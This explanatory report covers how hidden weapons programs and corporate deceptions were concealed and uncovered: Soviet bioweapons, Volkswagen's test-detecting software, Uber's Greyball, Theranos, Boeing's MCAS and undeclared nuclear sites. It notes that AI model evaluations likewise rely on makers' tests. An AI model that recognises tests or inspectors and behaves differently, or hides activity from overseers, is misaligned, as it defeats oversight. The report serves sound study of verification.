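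The Ministry of Defence did not open its institutes in exchange for similar help. In December 1998 American and Russian officers agreed in principle to exchange visits to military biodefence sites, but Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that Russia's three main military institutes were still closed. No treaty gives foreigners a right to enter them, and the officials who ran them under Yeltsin would have had to expose their own past work. Kelly thought Biopreparat had been on the edge of the program, supplying expertise and a respectable front. If he was right, inspectors saw the civilian institutes much more thoroughly than the main program they helped hide.

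### How far to trust the defectors

Kelly reports that the visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites the teams saw, even though his former colleagues had had more than a year to prepare. Pasechnik was describing institutes that he had run or knew well. His story about Ovchinnikov's memorandum deserves less confidence because it was second-hand.

Alibek had a broader view as deputy director, and his information helped Western teams plan the later visits. He is less reliable on purely military matters. He claimed publicly that the Soviet Union had planned to put biological warheads on its SS-18 intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg notes that Alibek did not mention this in his original debriefings and that American intelligence does not believe such a weapon existed. Alibek's staff totals for other ministries also call for caution, since he did not run those ministries.

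Both men came from Biopreparat, where even managers were not cleared to know how the General Staff meant to use the weapons. No comparable source has come forward from the military side, so historians know a lot about how the institutes worked but very little about the weapons' intended targets. Leitenberg and Zilinskas filled some gaps by interviewing other former scientists, but Russia has since made it a crime to disclose information about the program.

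### What Russia and the United States say now

Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission after Vladimir Putin came to power at the end of 1999. Its official position is that the Soviet program was entirely defensive, the same closed legend that Biopreparat staff were told. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute has praised Ovchinnikov for persuading the leadership to take "biosecurity" seriously. According to the encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention*, Russia became the first country to use the treaty's complaint procedure in 2022, when it made discredited allegations about biological weapons work in Ukraine.

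American findings have changed several times. In 2005 the State Department said that Russia "continues to maintain" an offensive program, according to the Arms Control Association (2005). Its 2012 report called it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations. The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* criticised this retreat. In 2021 the department returned to the firmer view that Russia has an offensive program and is violating the treaty, and it repeated this in 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry dismissed the 2021 report as "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (2021). The military institutes stayed closed to inspectors throughout, so the changes in the American wording must reflect either secret intelligence or politics, and the public cannot tell which.

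## How companies have hidden what their products do from regulators and boards

Companies cannot invoke state secrecy against inspectors, as Soviet officials could, or classify documents, as American officials can. They can claim that information is a *trade secret*, meaning that it is commercially valuable and they take reasonable steps to keep it from competitors. They can also make employees and business partners sign confidentiality agreements and sue those who break them. Neither trade secret claims nor confidentiality agreements give a company the right to deceive a regulator, and since 2016 American law has protected people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected crime.

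Companies have a different advantage because they control the test. Regulators can rarely afford to examine every product themselves, so they mostly read results that the maker supplies or test the product in ways the maker can predict. Outsiders also rely on the maker's results for many AI models.

### Volkswagen

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency to sell a car in the United States, and another from the California Air Resources Board to sell it in California. Both agencies relied on standard laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Manufacturers also had to describe and justify every device that altered the emissions controls.

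In 2006 Volkswagen engineers designing a diesel engine for the American market realised that they could not meet a new limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, with a car that enough people would buy. So they wrote software that recognised the published test and ran the emissions controls well enough for the car to pass. The controls did much less on the road, where the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen admitted this in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which also gives the best account of who knew.

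Some Volkswagen engineers objected in the autumn of 2006 to software that put cars into a special mode during emissions tests. That November, a manager in charge of engine development told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught. His successor approved the project again after a contentious meeting in October 2007. In 2012, parts began to fail in cars in use, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode too long, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior managers, who each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then refined the software to check whether the steering wheel was turning, because it isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen added this feature to older cars during maintenance and told regulators that the update was meant to improve the vehicles.

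The discrepancy came to light when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test cars on the road. By March 2014, the engineers had found that two of the three cars they tested, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit.

These measurements showed that something was wrong but not what caused it. The California board spent the next 17 months asking increasingly specific questions and running more tests. Volkswagen managers decided to conceal the software "while appearing to cooperate", and employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults. The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015 managers approved a script for continuing the deception at a meeting with the board the next day. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and revealed that the cars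 treated emissions differently on rollers and on the road. A manager formally admitted the cheating on 3 September while pretending he had only just learned of it. Around this time, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents. Several had taken remarks by a company lawyer as a hint to do so.

Regulators learned little from questions alone. In January 2015 the California board refused to approve Audi's larger diesel cars until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave that assurance on 24 March, and the board approved the cars the next day. In November, Audi admitted that these cars also contained illegal software.

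Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, and six executives and employees faced charges, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The $4.3 billion consisted of a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. A judge imposed the criminal penalty in April 2017, according to the department. Volkswagen had separately agreed to spend about $11 billion to compensate buyers and reduce pollution. The managers in the plea agreement all ranked below Volkswagen's management board, so the agreement does not settle what the board knew. American prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, and he has denied wrongdoing.

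### Uber

Uber began offering rides in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit. City officers gathered evidence by posing as customers and ordering cars through Uber's app. Uber used a tool called Greyball to tag accounts that it thought belonged to officials. The City of Portland's *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news* (2017) describes how tagged users saw a fake version of the app with "ghost cars".

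According to a summary by Gizmodo Australia, Uber identified officials by watching for people who repeatedly opened and closed the app in areas where investigators might be working, and by checking users' payment cards and social media accounts. Employees also looked up the device numbers of the cheapest phones in local shops, because city officials on small budgets often bought them.

The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to officials, and blocked 29 ride requests in two weeks. On 5 December 2014, one officer booked four cars outside a concert hall within half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled. The city described the cancellations in court papers against Uber that month, but nobody there seems to have suspected special software.

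The *New York Times* exposed Greyball in March 2017 with the help of current and former Uber employees, and reported that Uber's general counsel had approved the tool. Greyball was part of a wider program for excluding people who Uber believed were using its service improperly. When the story appeared, Uber had been operating legally in Portland for almost two years.

The bureau then checked for more recent evasion. Its officers inspected some drivers they had ordered through the app and others they approached in an airport waiting area. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to officials it recognised, the drivers ordered through the app should have done better. They did not, although the bureau acknowledged that this could not prove there had been no evasion. It also surveyed 60 other agencies, and 17 replied. Seven of these had suspected a ride-hailing company of evasion, and four said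 they had evidence. Only seven collected data from the companies, and two of those had a procedure for verifying it.

Uber answered only some of Portland's questions. The bureau noted that ride-hailing companies protect their data by citing trade secrets and the privacy of drivers and riders. The city did not fine Uber, according to Consumerist's *Uber Also Used ‘Greyball’ Software To Evade City Transportation Officials* (2017), but officials recommended more enforcement. Fortune (2017) reported that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation.

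### Theranos

Unlike Volkswagen and Uber, whose products worked, the blood-testing company Theranos hid the fact that its main invention mostly did not. Its founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, said its portable analyser could run a full range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The most detailed official account is the *Complaint* (2018) from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors. Holmes settled its allegations without admitting or denying them, but a jury convicted her in 2022 of defrauding investors.

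Theranos offered more than 200 tests but performed only about 12 of them on its own machines. It ran another 50 to 60 on commercial analysers that its engineers had modified. It used ordinary laboratory equipment for the rest or sent the samples elsewhere. Theranos never used the miniLab, the newest version of its machine, to test patients' blood in its clinical laboratory.

Investors and business partners relied on demonstrations that Theranos staged. In the summer of 2013, executives of a pharmacy chain gave blood samples in a room containing Theranos machines, and staff secretly ran some of the tests on modified commercial machines. Holmes also had rows of miniLabs placed in a room of the clinical laboratory and led the executives through it. From late 2013 the Food and Drug Administration told her that the company's analyser and tests needed its clearance, but she kept telling investors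 that Theranos was seeking clearance voluntarily. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter John Carreyrou later wrote that in 2013 a state laboratory inspector saw the room with the commercial analysers but not the one with Theranos's own.

The board was poorly equipped to notice this. George Shultz, a former secretary of state, introduced James Mattis to the company's products, and Mattis also became a director, according to Courthouse News. Other directors included Henry Kissinger and two former senators. One of the senators had been a surgeon, but no director specialised in laboratory testing. Holmes falsely told investors that the army had used the analyser on the battlefield and in medical helicopters. Theranos had earned only about $300,000 from three defence contracts. Mattis, a retired general, was well placed to correct Holmes's claim if he heard it.

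In early 2014 Holmes persuaded the board and shareholders to create a class of shares for her alone, with 100 votes each. She then owned just over half the company's shares but held more than 99 percent of the votes, so she could have replaced any director who opposed her.

At least one director, Shultz, received a warning. His grandson Tyler, who had worked in the laboratory, told him in 2014 that the tests were unreliable, but Shultz believed Holmes. When the company suspected Tyler of talking to Carreyrou, its lawyers confronted him about his duty of confidentiality.

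Carreyrou's articles began to appear in October 2015 and relied heavily on former employees. According to Fortune (2016), PFM, an investment fund that later sued Theranos, claimed that it began to learn the truth only from these articles. The fund had known since January 2014 that a few tests still needed a needle in the arm, but said it had been led to believe that Theranos's machines analysed nearly all of those samples too. Theranos closed its laboratories in 2016. According to the SEC, Holmes agreed to pay a penalty and give up voting control. A court later sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison.

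### Boeing

Boeing told one group at its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about a change to the 737 MAX but did not tell another. The first group decided whether a new airliner was airworthy, and the second decided how much extra training its pilots needed. Boeing wanted the training group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" generally meant sessions in a full flight simulator, which would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt.

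The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous model, which made its nose rise during a certain sharp, high-speed turn. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. In June 2015, Boeing employees told the FAA's training group that MCAS could activate only in that turn, at about Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (60 to 80 percent of the speed of sound). Boeing later extended the range down to Mach 0.2, which includes the speeds around takeoff and landing. It told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but not the training group, which provisionally chose Level B pilot training in August 2016.

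On 15 November 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX noticed MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told the two of them. A week later the pilot proposed that the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements delete MCAS from its draft report, saying it operated only outside normal flight. He repeated the request in January. The final report, published in July 2017, required Level B training and did not mention MCAS. The pilots' manuals did not mention it either. Boeing admitted all this in a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice.

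On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration group that set pilot training requirements did not learn that MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, could operate over a wider speed range than Boeing had disclosed until the software came under suspicion. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and the United States grounded the aircraft three days later.

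The 2021 agreement cost Boeing $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Most of the rest compensated airlines, and $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families, according to Michigan Public (2021). In May 2024 the Department of Justice found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up a proper program to prevent fraud. A year later the department still reached a deal that let Boeing avoid prosecution, despite objections from many of the families and from two senators quoted by OPB (2025). A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

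The 2021 agreement attributes the deception to the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, and one colleague. But a jury acquitted Forkner in 2022, after his lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat whom Boeing's engineers had kept uninformed. The company's admission still stands, but the verdict makes it less convincing to blame the two pilots. Other Boeing employees had known about the wider range before either of them and had told a different part of the FAA. Divisions within Boeing and the FAA, much like the compartments of a secret program, allowed a false description to survive for months before anyone knowingly concealed anything.

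### Who discovers corporate fraud

| Company | Start of the deception | How outsiders found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Manager's approval, November 2006 | University road tests, then an employee | Over 7 years to the tests, almost 9 to the admission |
| Uber | First blocked rides in Portland, December 2014 | Employees who spoke to a newspaper | 27 months |
| Theranos | First pharmacy customers, September 2013 | Employees who spoke to a newspaper | 25 months |
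| Boeing | Pilots' chat, November 2016 | A fatal crash | About 2 years |

No board or financial auditor exposed any of these deceptions, but these are famous cases with unusually good records, so they may not be typical. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied a much larger group of 216 alleged frauds at American companies with assets of more than $750 million. They drew these from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, excluding those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news items per case to identify who first set the exposure in motion. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the whistleblower, because the scandal was already emerging when her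 information came out.

Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, more than auditors (10 percent) or the SEC (7 percent). The media and regulators outside finance each exposed 13 percent, and shareholders exposed 3 percent. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 percent.

Their explanation is that employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their normal work, whereas a securities regulator has to search for it. But of the employees who came forward by name, 82 percent alleged that their companies had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. People who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. Such rewards are most often available in healthcare, where employees exposed 41 percent of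 the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

These shares cover only frauds that became public. The study may understate the role of boards, because frauds they quietly stop early never enter the data. It may also understate the role of employees, who could have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and analysts who got the credit.

### How much is never caught

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to estimate what share of corporate fraud stays hidden. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001, and all of them had to find new auditors after the Enron scandal. Journalists, investors and the new auditors had strong reasons to examine these companies closely, and could uncover frauds that had begun before anybody expected such scrutiny.

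Suppose that a share $f$ of companies commit fraud, whoever audits them. In normal times outsiders catch a fraction $d$ of the frauds, and under the extra scrutiny they catch a larger fraction $D$. Dividing the rate of exposed fraud among other companies by the rate among former Andersen clients gives

$$\frac{f d}{f D} = \frac{d}{D} \ge d,$$

because $D$ cannot be greater than 1. The ratio is therefore an upper limit on the share of frauds that outsiders normally catch. It ranged from 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed to 0.52 for cases that led to SEC enforcement releases. The researchers' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. They infer that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7 to 14 percent.

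The main weakness is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were 1.5 times as likely to commit fraud, the upper limit would rise from 0.33 to about 0.5. The researchers reply that earlier studies found no more corrected accounts among Andersen's clients than among similar companies. They also point out that Andersen was convicted of obstructing justice, not of bad auditing, and that the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. This defence is reasonable, but it relies partly on frauds and errors that somebody had already detected.

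The results also depend on which data and definitions are used. In an earlier draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2014), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that a quarter of fraud was caught and that one in seven companies committed it. Their 2023 paper estimates that 41 percent of companies misstate their accounts in an average year, even ignoring clerical errors, whereas *Fraud Power Laws* cites a range of 10 to 22 percent from another researcher's model. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because companies settle these lawsuits before any court rules on whether they meant to deceive.

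All these figures concern what companies told investors, so they are only a rough guide to how often companies deceive safety regulators. The closest equivalent to the Andersen episode came after Volkswagen's admission, when governments began testing other makers' diesels on the road. In 2016 British officials reported that none of the 37 popular models they tested stayed within the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. They found no sign that any maker outside the Volkswagen group had used software like Volkswagen's, and European law at the time did not require cars to meet that limit on the road.

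## Undeclared nuclear sites and how they were found

Volkswagen could cheat because it could predict how regulators would test its cars. Nuclear inspectors long had a similar weakness because they checked the sites that governments had declared, so several governments did their secret work elsewhere.

### What safeguards check

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets five states keep nuclear weapons. Every other member promises never to make them and accepts *safeguards*, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

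Inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that getting enough of the right kind of material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that both metals are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and radioactive. Each government declares how much it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the plants and monitor the plants with cameras.

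The accounting works like a shop's stocktaking. Inspectors take the opening stock $B$, add what came in ($I$), subtract what went out ($O$) and compare the result with the stock they find at the end ($E$). The gap is the "material unaccounted for":

$$\text{MUF} = B + I - O - E$$

A plant's plutonium accounts rarely balance exactly, even when nothing has been stolen, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1 percent, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept one false alarm in twenty years, they must ignore any gap smaller than about 1.65 standard errors (132 kg). They have a 95 percent chance of catching a theft only if at least twice that amount, 264 kg, is missing. The IAEA's working figure for a first bomb is 8 kg, so a thief could take enough for about 30 bombs and still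 have some chance of escaping notice. Inspectors make theft easier to detect by closing the accounts more often and by using cameras and seals. Few countries have such a plant, and at an ordinary power reactor inspectors can count the fuel assemblies.

A bigger problem is material that never enters the accounts. A government can mine its own uranium and enrich it in an undeclared building while accurately accounting for all its declared material. According to The New York Review of Books, Iran's original agreement let inspectors visit only declared sites, and only with advance notice. The IAEA could in principle demand a "special inspection" of another site, but it almost never did, because this amounted to a public accusation. Governments also did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so they could legally build most of it in secret.

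### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's members changed these rules after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden from them. In 1992 the agency's board asked governments to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. In 1997 it approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, its centrifuge workshops, its exports of specialised equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and can take samples at locations the state never declared, without having to accuse anybody first.

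More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Syria had not accepted it when it built a secret reactor. Iran followed it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped each time during a dispute with Western governments.

Baker finds that safeguards with the protocol have had no known major failure, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared sites. But this record, like counts of corporate fraud, leaves out any failures that nobody has discovered.

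### Swabs, pictures, purchases and people

Enrichment plants and reactors shed microscopic particles. Inspectors collect them by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles to tell whether uranium is natural, enriched or irradiated in a reactor. Cleaning rarely removes all of them. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric and renovated the building, but inspectors still found enriched uranium there. Inspectors cannot tell from a particle alone how it arrived. Iran blamed second-hand equipment from abroad, and the IAEA later concluded that this probably explained most of the highly enriched particles. Inspectors have also found uranium at three other Iranian sites, and in 2022 the agency's board demanded "technically credible explanations" for it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's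 *The IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2023).

Satellite pictures show digging, fences, cooling equipment and power lines. They are most useful before a building has its roof, because a finished enrichment hall can look like a warehouse.

Investigators can also track purchases, because enrichment needs special steel, magnets, pumps and motors that few companies make. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons program two months later. But many of these goods also have civilian uses, so a purchase rarely proves what the buyer wants them for.

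Human sources can explain what the pictures and purchases mean. Hvylya's *CIA defectors enable Stuxnet, the Iran deal and the 2025 air strikes*, which summarises a *New Yorker* article, describes an Iranian scientist, code-named Ejection, who had access to the enrichment plant at Natanz. CIA headquarters wanted him back in Iran rather than safe in America. Gary Samore, a former American official who worked on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, told the magazine that negotiators were confident the deal covered all of Iran's enrichment because the CIA knew the program so well.

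The IAEA has no spies and, according to Baker, depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. Those agencies decide what to share and when, and their governments often have their own disputes with the suspected country.

### The samples that did not match: North Korea in 1992

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear material until 1992. That May, it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor, in a single run in 1990. Inspectors took surface wipes and waste samples from the separation plant and used them to work out when North Korea had separated the plutonium.

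Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then works as a clock. If we ignore the much slower decay of the americium itself, the ratio after $t$ years is

$$\frac{\text{americium-241}}{\text{plutonium-241}} = 2^{t/14.3} - 1.$$

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 indicates how long ago plutonium was separated. In 1992, a ratio of about 0.05 would indicate separation one year earlier, 0.10 two years earlier and 0.16 three years earlier. North Korea had declared a single run in 1990, which should have left plutonium of one age, but the samples pointed to separate runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors,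 which suggested that there was more plutonium somewhere.

The ratio gives a date but not a quantity, so inspectors wanted to sample two waste sites that North Korea had not declared. In February 1993 American officials showed the IAEA's board satellite pictures of workers disguising the sites with earth and trees. The agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. American analysts estimated that the country might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but inspectors never got the samples they could have used to check that estimate.

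### Who knew first

Routine safeguards inspections uncovered none of the hidden programs below. In most cases, a foreign intelligence agency knew something about the program well before inspectors or the public did.

| Program | Early discovery by outsiders | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel | American spy planes, 1958 | Press reports, December 1960 |
| Iraq's enrichment program | A defector and postwar inspectors, 1991 | The same inspections |
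| Natanz, Iran | American intelligence, about 2001 | Exiles' press conference, August 2002 |
| Fordow, Iran | Western intelligence, some years before 2009 | Western leaders' announcement, September 2009 |
| Reactor in eastern Syria | Israeli intelligence, early 2007 | Israeli bombing, September 2007, and an American briefing in 2008 |
| South Africa's bombs | Soviet satellite pictures of a test site, 1977 | President's speech, March 1993 |

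### Dimona: photographs and guided tours

Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the United States, which opposed an Israeli bomb, was the outsider best placed to check on it. American U-2 aircraft photographed the construction at Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. Analysts suspected a reactor, but the Eisenhower administration did little. Israeli officials told American diplomats that the site was a textile plant and later that it was for metallurgical research. After newspapers reported on the site in December 1960, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that Israel was building a research reactor for peaceful purposes.

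President Kennedy insisted that American scientists visit Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, and they went about once a year until 1969. The Israelis chose the dates and the route, and a visit in 1962 lasted about 45 minutes. According to later accounts, the Israelis built a false control room and bricked up the lifts to an underground plant where they separated plutonium. The visitors reported no sign of weapons work. Their reports may have done more harm than no visits would have, because American officials who preferred not to confront Israel could cite them. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the underground plant to the London *Sunday Times*.

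### Iraq: a method nobody was watching for

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and confirmed that all the reactor fuel was there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in nearby buildings that the inspectors had no right to enter.

Western governments were watching for purchases of centrifuge parts, and Iraq did buy some. But its largest uranium enrichment effort used calutrons, the electromagnetic machines the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. Calutrons consume so much power for so little enriched uranium that analysts assumed nobody would build them again. Much of the technology was unclassified, and Iraq could make many of the parts itself.

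After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. A defector told American officials about Iraq's calutrons, machines used to enrich uranium, and satellites tracked the equipment as Iraqi crews moved it between military bases. In June 1991 a team led by David Kay photographed trucks driving the machines away while guards fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program in July.

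Iraq made a further admission in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. It said that in 1990 it had started a crash program to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking. Inspectors visited only twice a year, so Iraq might have removed the fuel between visits.

### Natanz and Arak: a press conference

On 14 August 2002 Alireza Jafarzadeh, a spokesman for the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about two secret nuclear sites. The council is the political front of an exiled opposition movement, the People's Mojahedin (MEK), which the United States listed at the time as a terrorist organisation.

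*Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002) describes how Iran concealed its nuclear projects at Natanz and Arak. Officials disguised the Natanz project as a scheme to stop the spread of the desert. The local governor's office could not find out what it was, and guards turned away a deputy governor of the province. A front company ran the work at Arak, where Iran was building a plant to produce heavy water, a material used in some reactors. The state planning and budget organisation did not supervise the money, and the atomic energy organisation's personnel office had no record of the project.

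When inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003, Iran had installed over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in a pilot plant and was building a commercial plant for more than 50,000, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update* (2003). Because of the 180-day rule, building Natanz in secret was not clearly illegal. But the inquiry showed that Iran had secretly imported uranium in 1991 and used some of it in experiments, which did break its agreement. The IAEA's board, divided by the war in Iraq, did not declare Iran in non-compliance until September 2005.

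### Did the exiles find Natanz?

The exiles were almost certainly not the first to find Natanz. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), by the analyst Jeffrey Lewis, relies mainly on a December 2002 trade journal article by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Hibbs reported that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, from satellite pictures and purchasing records. The United States had given the IAEA the coordinates about six months before the article. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012) dates the American briefing to nearly three months before the exiles' press conference.

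Much of this account comes from unnamed officials, and American intelligence agencies had an interest in denying that exiles had made the discovery first. But the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, also confirmed the timing of the briefing, and he had no reason to protect the CIA's reputation.

It is harder to tell whether somebody gave the exiles the information. Lewis believes they repeated an intelligence leak. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* calls it "widely believed" that the leak came from Israel. An opinion article, Middle East Forum's *Iran's Mojahedin-e Khalq Organization Is Now Irrelevant. Will It Disband?*, argues that foreign agencies used the group to hide their own role, which would explain why the group's revelations have varied so much in quality. But a group with a few real sources and a strong wish for publicity might have the same uneven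 record. John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence, instead credited opponents of the regime inside Iran. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, objects that Negroponte did not hold that post until 2005.

Jafarzadeh's statement fits either account. He gave street addresses, managers' names and details of an office quarrel, none of which satellite images could show, so somebody had a source in Iran. But he did not mention enrichment at Natanz, and the group described the site as a nuclear fuel production plant, according to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002). American analysts already suspected otherwise, so if an agency did pass on the location, it apparently left out the most important conclusion. That December, Corey Hinderstein of a Washington research institute became the first to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge plant.

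Whoever supplied the information, the international attention it drew helped the IAEA press Iran for access to the site. The agency already had the coordinates but needed Iran's permission to enter.

### Fordow: an announcement forced by discovery

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that the plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom, and that their intelligence agencies had been watching it for years. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. Western officials believed Iran had disclosed the plant only because it had learned of their surveillance.

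They had kept quiet partly because they wanted firmer evidence, since tunnels can have many uses. In the meantime, the IAEA knew nothing certain about the site. Iran said it had respected the 180-day rule. It had agreed to the stricter rule in 2003 but renounced it in 2007, which the IAEA says no state can do on its own.

### Syria: inspectors after the bombs

American analysts noticed a large square building near the Euphrates before 2007 but could not tell what it was for. Syria had covered it with false walls and a roof and hidden the pipes that carried its cooling water. In early 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside the building, reportedly by copying them from a Syrian official's computer. The photographs showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon.

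Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria on 6 September 2007. Syria cleared the rubble and put up a new building. The IAEA received the evidence about the site only in April 2008, when the American government made it public. Inspectors who visited that June found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor. Bashar al-Assad's government denied this until it fell in December 2024. In its *EU Statement*, the European Union has since welcomed contacts between Syria and the IAEA about the former government's nuclear activities.

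### South Africa: a confession to check

President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that South Africa had built six atomic bombs and dismantled them. Foreign governments had long suspected a weapons program. In 1977 the Soviet Union had spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert by satellite, and diplomatic pressure made South Africa abandon it. But outsiders did not know how many bombs the country had built, or that it had taken them apart before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

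Inspectors were already auditing South Africa's enriched uranium when de Klerk disclosed the nuclear weapons program. They now also had to check that the country had not kept any weapons. They compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the remaining uranium stock and eventually found the government's account consistent. They could do this because the government wanted outsiders to believe it and opened its records and sites to them.

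### False alarms: an empty tunnel in North Korea

In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. Officials suspected it was meant to house a new reactor or plutonium plant, which would have broken a 1994 deal that froze nuclear work at Yongbyon. Satellite pictures showed thousands of workers digging, but not what would go inside.

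North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit. It let the Americans in after Washington promised more food aid, though American officials denied that this was a payment. In May 1999 a team found empty, unfinished tunnels whose layout did not suit a reactor or a plutonium plant. A second visit a year later found nothing new. The visits showed that North Korea had not broken the deal at that site, but they could not establish what it had once planned to build there.

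### False alarms: Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq in 1991 and were determined not to do so again. In 2002 most American agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. They relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department disagreed, because the tubes matched the dimensions of an artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

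President Bush also said that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. When the IAEA received documents describing a sale by Niger, its staff quickly found that they were forged. One letter dated 2000 carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than ten years earlier.

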